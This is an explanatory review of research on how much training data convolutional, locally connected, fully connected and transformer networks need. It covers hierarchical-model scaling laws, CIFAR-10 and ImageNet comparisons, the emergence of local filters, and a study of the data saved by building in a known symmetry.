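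The transformer's loss fell in stages. Its plateaus matched the lowest loss achievable with the last one, three or seven visible symbols. The researchers calculated these values exactly for 64 random tasks and averaged them. The CNN's loss passed the same levels in the same order, but much faster. For several combinations of v and m, the transformers' excess loss followed the slope predicted without sharing, while the CNNs' followed the slope predicted with sharing.

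Cagnetta and colleagues trained the CNNs with stochastic gradient descent and the transformers with Adam, so the optimiser could have caused the difference. To check this, they also trained a transformer with stochastic gradient descent on the task with v = 16 and m = 4. It learned more slowly than with Adam, but only by a constant factor. The two learning curves overlapped after the number of steps was rescaled, so the difference in slope came from the architecture rather than the optimiser.

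Transformers and CNNs appear to learn the same hidden symbols. Replacing a hidden symbol in the tree strongly changed the last layer's activity once training had passed the corresponding stage, whereas keeping the symbol and changing only the rule used to expand it had little effect. This happened level by level in both architectures, so they differ in how many examples they need to learn each level.

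The transformer follows the law for networks without weight sharing, even though it uses the same weight matrices at every position. A possible reason is that its wiring does not determine which symbols form a pair. It has to learn the pairs through attention, partly from the position codes, and learning to pair x₁₃ with x₁₄ need not help it pair x₁ with x₂. A matched CNN has the same grouping built in everywhere. This explanation is untested, and the transformers in these experiments had only attention layers, without the small feedforward network that ordinary transformers apply at each position. Such a network could make it easier to reuse rules, so the slope may be different for ordinary transformers.

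The evidence for the exponents also covers a short range. All the experiments used four levels, which gives only three thresholds. The researchers compared the curves with predicted slopes instead of reporting fitted exponents. Varying m tests the ratio m^(ℓ−1) well, but using six or eight levels would test the power law better.

Because online training shows each example only once, it also can't distinguish a network that learns slowly from one that needs more data. For example, the same transformer "needed" different numbers of examples with each of the two optimisers. Training repeatedly on fixed sets of different sizes, as in the classification experiments, would separate slow learning from a need for more data.

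### Locality without weight sharing

The CNN differs from the transformer in both locality and weight sharing. To separate the two effects, Cagnetta and colleagues trained an LCN on a task with v = 24 and m = 6. The table compares its loss curve with the two thresholds.

| Drop in the loss | Level ℓ | Without sharing | With sharing | LCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 | about 6,900 | about 6,900 | close to the CNN |
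| Third | 2 | about 250,000 | about 41,000 | noticeably later than the CNN |
| Fourth | 3 | about 9 million | about 250,000 | later still |

The LCN also followed the CNN during the first drop, which only requires learning how x₁₅ affects x₁₆. After the second drop, its curve had the same shape as the transformer's once the number of steps was rescaled by a constant. The LCN and CNN curves diverge where their formulas do, because m^(ℓ−1) equals 1 at the first level and exceeds 1 from the second level on.

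Weight sharing is therefore the likely cause of the better exponent. Locality gives the LCN the correct pairs at every position, but the LCN still has to learn the rules for distant pairs from their weak correlations with the target. On this task, locality apparently changes the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor, whereas in classification its benefit seemed to grow with depth.

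The LCN comparison uses only one choice of v and m, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not test FCNs. Like an LCN, an FCN can't transfer rules between positions, so it should do no better than the scaling law without weight sharing, and it may need a further factor of data to find the pairs.

### More targets instead of more sharing

The last-token task has only one target per string, so most of the string is far from it. Real language models usually train on many positions at once. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* includes an experiment of this kind, in which a transformer fills in symbols masked at random positions. The tasks had v = 16, four levels, groups of two and between three and seven rules per symbol. The number of examples needed grew as v·m^(L+1), as the last-token formula predicts *with* sharing.

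A likely reason is that every pair is now close to some target. The transformer can learn the lowest rules at each position from nearby masked symbols, so it doesn't need to transfer them from elsewhere. If so, the CNN's better exponent on the last-token task is due as much to the single target as to the architecture. However, the two studies used different transformers and measured success differently, so the comparison is not controlled. The masked-symbol experiment also used only one random seed.

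Changing the prediction target can improve the exponent further. The same study trained a transformer of equal size with data2vec, a method in which a network predicts the internal representations of a second copy of itself instead of symbols. The copy's weights are a running average of the first network's. Once the network has learned some hidden symbols, they become part of what it must predict, much as in the clustering algorithm that needs about v·m³ examples. The number of examples data2vec needed grew similarly, as m to the power 2.8, with an uncertainty of about 0.4. For four levels, this reduces the growth from m⁵ to m³ without changing the architecture.

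### Trees that vary

The fixed tree suits the CNN because the CNN's patches always coincide with the tree's groups. Cagnetta and colleagues suggested that attention might have an advantage when the tree varies from string to string, because a transformer can vary which positions it combines.

So far, the evidence on varying trees comes from classification. Parley and colleagues compared a transformer, a CNN with overlapping patches, and a network that mirrors the steps of a parser, with separate filters for groups of two and three. As predicted, the amount of data each network needed grew as the square of the vocabulary size v. With three levels, the parser-like network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the CNN was in between. Architecture therefore changed a factor but not the exponent of v. However, each comparison held the number of levels L fixed, so a factor that depends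 on L, such as s^L, would also have looked like a constant.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained ordinary transformers with feedforward parts to predict the last token of strings generated from varying trees. The strings had three levels and 1,872 possible tree shapes. The loss again fell in stages, each associated with a new level of hidden symbols, so this behaviour requires neither an attention-only design nor a fixed tree. Parley left the number of examples per stage for later work and did not train CNNs, so it is unknown whether the CNN keeps its better exponent when the trees vary.

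### Exponents on real text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the same reasoning to real text without assuming a particular tree. Suppose that correlations between tokens n places apart fall as n^(−β), and that the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards its limit as n^(−γ) when the model can use n previous tokens. Noise in P training tokens is about 1/√P, so correlations are detectable up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If a model quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its excess loss falls as

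P^(−γ/(2β)).

On the RHM with v = 16 and m = 4, β and γ are both 2, and the formula gives the transformer's exponent of −1/2. With statistics measured from text, the formula predicts −0.185 for TinyStories, a collection of short synthetic stories, and −0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The learning curves of several types of transformer agreed with these predictions, so their design differences did not noticeably change the exponent.

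The study did not compare learning curves for CNNs. The researchers consider it possible that many deep architectures, perhaps including CNNs, share the same exponent on text and differ only by a factor, but they note that CNNs beat the equivalent law on the RHM, which suggests that better exponents may exist. Halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much text with an exponent of −0.185, but would take 6.5 times as much with twice that exponent.

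An architecture could obtain this gain as CNNs do on the RHM only if the same rules applied in the same way at regularly spaced positions in the text. The tree-shaped models of Das and colleagues are only a partial test of this, because they used separate merging weights at each position and so lacked much of the weight sharing that gave CNNs their advantage on the RHM. With equal numbers of weights and training steps, these models beat shallow transformers on short contexts, but not deep ones on long contexts.

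## Evidence from real images and measured symmetry gains

CNNs also need far less data than FCNs on photographs. In a 2026 comparison, an FCN trained on 50,000 images was less accurate than CNNs trained on 5,000. FCNs have caught up on some image tasks, but only with millions of extra images and training methods that supply some of the knowledge about images that FCNs lack. Nobody knows the hierarchy behind a photograph, so these comparisons can't test the factor s^L directly.

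### An estimate for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula, n_c·m^L, to estimate how many of these images a CNN should need. They assumed three levels (L) and 5 to 15 rules per symbol (m), which gives a range from 10·5³ = 1,250 to 10·15³ = 33,750 images. They also trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, on subsets of CIFAR-10 and judged its data requirement to be comparable with this range.

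The fit is loose because the top of the range is 27 times the bottom and the number of levels is a guess. Two levels would give a range of 250 to 2,250 images, and four would give 6,250 to 506,250.

The learning curve on CIFAR-10 also has a different shape from the one on the RHM. On the RHM, a CNN's error drops steeply around one training set size, and the usual threshold for ten classes is an error of 9%. On CIFAR-10, Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained a ResNet-18 whose error fell gradually, from 36% with 5,000 images to 14.4% with all 50,000. This network would need more than 50,000 images to reach the 9% threshold, which is above the estimated range. The estimate therefore gives at most a rough order of magnitude.

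### FCNs and CNNs on equal numbers of images

Zhouluo's June 2026 study is also the most recent comparison of FCNs and CNNs trained on equal amounts of data. It includes an FCN with three hidden layers and a version of AlexNet, an early deep CNN, adapted to small images. None of the networks was trained with augmentation, the common practice of adding altered copies of the training images. Their accuracies on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

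| Training images | FCN | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 64.0% |
| 10,000 | 47.5% | 62.3% | 73.8% |
| 20,000 | 50.6% | 68.1% | 79.5% |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 72.1% | 82.4% |
| 50,000 | 54.7% | 76.5% | 85.6% |

Both CNNs were more accurate with 5,000 training images than the FCN was with 50,000, so they needed less than a tenth of the data to match its best accuracy. The FCN fit its training set well, with more than 97.5% accuracy.

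Between 5,000 and 50,000 images, the gap widens with more data, because the error falls roughly as P^(−0.4) for ResNet-18 but only as P^(−0.1) for the FCN. At these rates, halving the error takes about six times as many images for ResNet-18 and about a thousand times as many for the FCN. If its trend continued, the FCN would need about half a million images to match the accuracy ResNet-18 reaches with 5,000. The ratio of images needed depends on the target accuracy, so no single factor describes the gap.

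The results are similar on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images but 100 classes. The FCN reached 26.5% with 50,000 images, and ResNet-18 reached 28.1% with 5,000. AlexNet was barely ahead of the FCN at 5,000 images (16.9% against 16.1%) but far ahead at 50,000 (43.2% against 26.5%), so a CNN's advantage may appear only with enough data.

Zhouluo reported each network's best test accuracy during training, which makes all the figures slightly too high. Zhouluo also used a single random seed. ResNet-18's accuracy with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images is given once as 85.6% and once as 86.8%, so differences of a point mean little. The gap between the architectures is much larger, but locality and weight sharing may not explain all of it, because ResNet-18 also has five times as many weights as the FCN, many more layers, and connections that skip layers.

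Zhouluo's experiment with wavelet features does suggest that the FCN lacked local information. Adding these precomputed summaries of local patterns raised the FCN's accuracy from 55.2% to 61.2% and lowered ResNet-18's from 86.8% to 85.0%.

The measured ratios neither confirm nor refute the factor, because pixels are not equivalent to RHM symbols. Counting each pixel as one symbol would make s^L 1,024 for these images, but a pixel carries much less information about the label than a symbol does in the RHM, and neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical.

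### Removing one property at a time

Neyshabur made a cleaner comparison in 2020 by starting with a CNN and removing first weight sharing, then locality. The deep CNN had eight convolutional layers, the shallow CNN had one, and both ended with two fully connected layers. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with data augmentation.

| Network | Deep, 400 passes through the data | Shallow, 4,000 passes |
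|---|---|---|
| CNN | 88.8% | 87.1% |
| LCN | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| FCN | 64.8% | 78.6% |

Removing weight sharing lowered the deep network's accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, and removing locality lowered it by another 21. For the shallow network, the drops were 1.2 and 7.2 points. Neyshabur concluded that the main benefit of convolution comes from locality. In the tentative split for the RHM, by contrast, locality and weight sharing contributed equally.

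The two results need not conflict. The accuracies were measured at a fixed training set size, so we can't tell from them how many more images the LCN or the FCN would need to match the CNN. Augmentation may also have hidden part of the benefit of weight sharing. If it shifts an image by a few pixels, an LCN is trained on the same pattern in several places and can learn it in each without new photographs.

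Additional layers made no difference to FCNs on the RHM, but here the deep FCN did much worse than the shallow one, and training it for 4,000 passes did not help.

### Whether more data closes the gap

Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) trained FCNs on far more images in *Scaling MLPs*. They first trained the networks on about 12 million labelled photographs in 11,000 classes (pre-training), then on a smaller target data set. The next table compares these networks with networks trained only on the target data.

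| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, no augmentation | 58.1% | 30.5% | 8.7% |
| FCN, augmentation | 75.4% | 50.4% | 31.7% |
| Pre-trained FCN, no augmentation | 69.9% | 43.0% | 15.2% |
| Pre-trained FCN, augmentation | 91.5% | 76.4% | 38.7% |
| Larger pre-trained FCN, augmentation | 94.2% | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 93.2% | 75.6% | 69.7% |

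With pre-training and augmentation, the larger FCN overtakes ResNet-18 on both CIFAR data sets. An FCN can therefore learn from data much of what a CNN has built in. But the FCN was trained on 240 times as many photographs as CIFAR-10 contains, while ResNet-18 had no pre-training. The result shows that extra data can make up for the FCN's architecture, but it does not show that the two architectures perform equally when both receive that data.

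On ImageNet, the FCN stays far behind ResNet-18, perhaps partly because Bachmann and colleagues shrank the FCN's images to 64 by 64 pixels, while ResNet-18 received them at the original resolution. They also suggest that FCNs struggle to find objects away from the centre of the image.

Bachmann and colleagues then asked how best to divide a growing computing budget between a larger network and more images. For FCNs, the best number of images grew as the budget to the power 0.65 and the best number of weights as the budget to the power 0.35. With ten times the budget, an FCN should therefore train on about 4.5 times as many images and have about 2.2 times as many weights. For the same increase, earlier work on language transformers recommended about 3.2 times as much data and 3.2 times as many weights. Bachmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the FCN's weaker inductive bias, which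 must be offset with more examples.

Vision transformers lie between CNNs and FCNs. They cut an image into patches, process every patch with the same weights, and use attention to combine information from any set of patches. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) summarises the original experiments, in which vision transformers did worse on smaller data sets than hybrids that received CNN features instead of raw patches. The difference disappeared on larger data sets, and accuracy was still rising at 300 million images. *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025) reports that vision transformers overtook ResNets in the same experiments as the pre-training set grew.

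*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (November 2026) found a similar pattern for a different measure, how closely the activity inside various networks matches activity in the brain's visual areas. With few pre-training images, the architectures differed widely. A convolutional network modelled on the visual system scored well, and vision transformers lagged behind. The differences shrank with more images, and some vision transformers moved ahead. This supports the idea that architecture matters most when data are scarce, although a better match with the brain does not imply higher accuracy. Vision transformers also have built-in patches and shared weights, so their success does not show that FCNs would catch up with the same amount of data.

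### Augmentation as a substitute for architecture

In Bachmann and colleagues' experiments, augmentation helped FCNs more than pre-training on 12 million images did. An FCN trained only on CIFAR-10 with augmentation reached 75.4% accuracy, while one pre-trained on the 12 million images without augmentation reached 69.9%.

Bachmann and colleagues used augmentations including mirror images, random crops and blends of two pictures. A crop moves the object within the frame but keeps the label, so the network learns that the label does not depend on the object's exact position. A CNN needs less of this augmentation because it shares its weights across positions. They therefore describe augmentation as an indirect inductive bias, and they found that it made the features learned by FCNs more local.

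Bachmann and colleagues also averaged the larger FCN's predictions over 100 random crops of each test image. This raised its accuracy from 43.3% to 51.5% on ImageNet, but only from 94.2% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10, where objects are usually centred.

Augmentation reduces the number of photographs an FCN needs, but someone must already know which changes leave the label intact. This is easy for small shifts of a photograph. On the RHM, the corresponding change would be to exchange synonyms, which would require knowing the rules the network is supposed to learn.

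### How an FCN can become local

Nearby pixels in photographs are correlated, whether or not the images are labeled. The RHM tasks used to measure the FCN's disadvantage lacked such correlations. Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, showed that an FCN can use these correlations to develop local filters.

An FCN with 100 hidden units learned to distinguish two classes of artificial 28 by 28 pixel images with over 98% accuracy. The classes differed in the distance over which pixels were correlated. Each image was made by drawing smooth random values from a Gaussian distribution and passing them through a function that pushes values towards two extremes, which creates sharp edges. About half of the FCN's hidden units developed large weights only in a small region of the image. In related experiments, these regions together covered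 the whole input, and the filters resembled those of a CNN trained on the same task. The FCN had developed approximate versions of both locality and weight sharing.

Correlations between pairs of pixels were not enough to make the filters local. Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with Gaussian images that had the same pairwise correlations but no sharp edges. None of the network's filters became local, though its accuracy was only slightly lower.

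A simplified network with one unit explains the difference. Leaving out the average over the two classes, its weights w change during training according to

dw/dt = a·C·w + b·ΔT(w, w, w).

C contains the correlations between pairs of pixels, and ΔT measures how far the joint statistics of four pixels depart from those of a Gaussian distribution. The coefficients a and b depend on the state of the unit. For Gaussian images, ΔT is zero and only the first term remains. Since C depends only on the distance between pixels, it is the same across the image, and the weights settle into waves that extend over all of it. The second term can concentrate the weights in one place. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) later explained in more detail how these higher-order statistics drive this concentration, and its predictions also held for networks with many units.

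This kind of learning appears to take a lot of data. In one experiment with a fixed training set, Ingrosso and Goldt used 10 million examples of only 100 numbers each. They did not determine how few examples would suffice, but they showed that the local structure in ΔT becomes clear only with enough samples. They also note that FCNs trained in the ordinary way to classify real images do not develop convolutional structure.

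Other training methods can lead a fully connected network to learn local filters. Neyshabur's β-LASSO shrinks every weight slightly at each step and sets the smallest ones to zero. It raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 78.6% to 85.2%, close to the locally connected network's 85.9%. The first-layer filters became local, although nothing in the method indicates which pixels are neighbours. The augmented training images may have helped make them local, since augmentation for photographs relies on their spatial layout.

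Neyshabur left weight sharing to later work. *Weight-Sharing Regularization* (2023) added a penalty that pushes weights toward equal values, and an FCN trained on CIFAR-10 developed similar local filters at different positions. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) found that repeatedly removing small weights from FCNs trained on images also leaves local filters. Local filters did not form with artificial data that had the same means and pairwise correlations as the images but no higher-order structure, which agrees with Ingrosso and Goldt's explanation.

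An FCN can also inherit locality from a CNN. d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a CNN, converted it into the equivalent FCN, and continued training with all weights free to change. According to Bachmann and colleagues, the FCN performed well if the CNN had trained for long enough before the conversion. The difficulty therefore lies in reaching such weights from a random start.

### What a known symmetry is worth

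Convolution relies on a symmetry: moving a pattern often leaves its meaning unchanged. Theory for kernel methods predicts that building in a symmetry with n equivalent versions of each input reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about n. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested this prediction for small neural networks on a task whose symmetry is known exactly.

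Each input is a point at angle θ in a ring around the origin. Its label is 1 if cos(nθ) is positive and 0 otherwise, which divides the ring into 2n sectors with alternating labels. Rotating a point by 1/n of a full turn doesn't change its correct label. Adly used n = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12, and flipped 5% of the labels at random.

All the networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. The symmetric network applied the same weights to all n rotated copies of a point and averaged the n outputs. A control network also averaged over n rotated copies, but each rotation was only 0.7 times the correct angle. The table lists the smallest training set with which at least three of five runs reached 80% accuracy.

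| n | Plain network | Symmetric network | Ratio | Wrong rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 800 |
| 4 | 200 | 50 | 4 | 800 |
| 6 | 800 | 100 | 8 | 3,200 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 200 | 8 | 6,400 |
| 12 | 6,400 | 400 | 16 | not reached |

If the ratio were exactly n, a plot of its logarithm against the logarithm of n would have a slope of 1. The measured slope is 1.28, with a 95% interval of 0.92 to 2.05. The interval includes 1, but it leaves out the variation between runs. The training set sizes also double at each step, so every entry is accurate only to within a factor of two.

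A smaller replication with new random seeds gave a slope of only about 0.5. With variation between runs included, the interval was −0.63 to 1.72, which is compatible with a benefit that does not grow. The slope also depended on the accuracy required, falling from 0.96 for a 70% target to 0.14 for an 85% target. Adly describes the study as exploratory, partly because he chose this slope as the main measure after seeing the first results. The study supports the direction of the theory's prediction but provides little evidence for its size.

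Adly also tested a form of augmentation, training a network on all n rotated copies of each point but testing it on only one. For n of 3 or more, this network never reached 80% in the main experiment, even with 6,400 examples. When Adly averaged its outputs over the rotations in the test as well, it matched the symmetric network exactly.

This is weak evidence against ordinary augmentation, because the training loss used only the average output over the n copies. Suppose that n is 4, the correct answer is positive, and the four outputs are 7, −1, −1 and −1. Their average is +1, which is correct, but three of the four outputs are wrong, and ordinary augmentation would penalise each of those errors separately. The match is exact because a network that averages over all rotations in both training and testing is the symmetric network.

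Averaging over the wrong rotations was worse than using no symmetry. For n between 3 and 8, the control network needed four to 16 times as many examples as the plain one, because this averaging mixes points with different labels. The symmetric network's advantage over the control clearly grows with n, but the measured slopes are too uncertain to establish that the control's disadvantage against the plain network also grows. A CNN whose patches or shared weights do not fit its data could be at a similar disadvantage, but Adly's task has neither patches nor a hierarchy, so it can't be used to estimate the size of that disadvantage.
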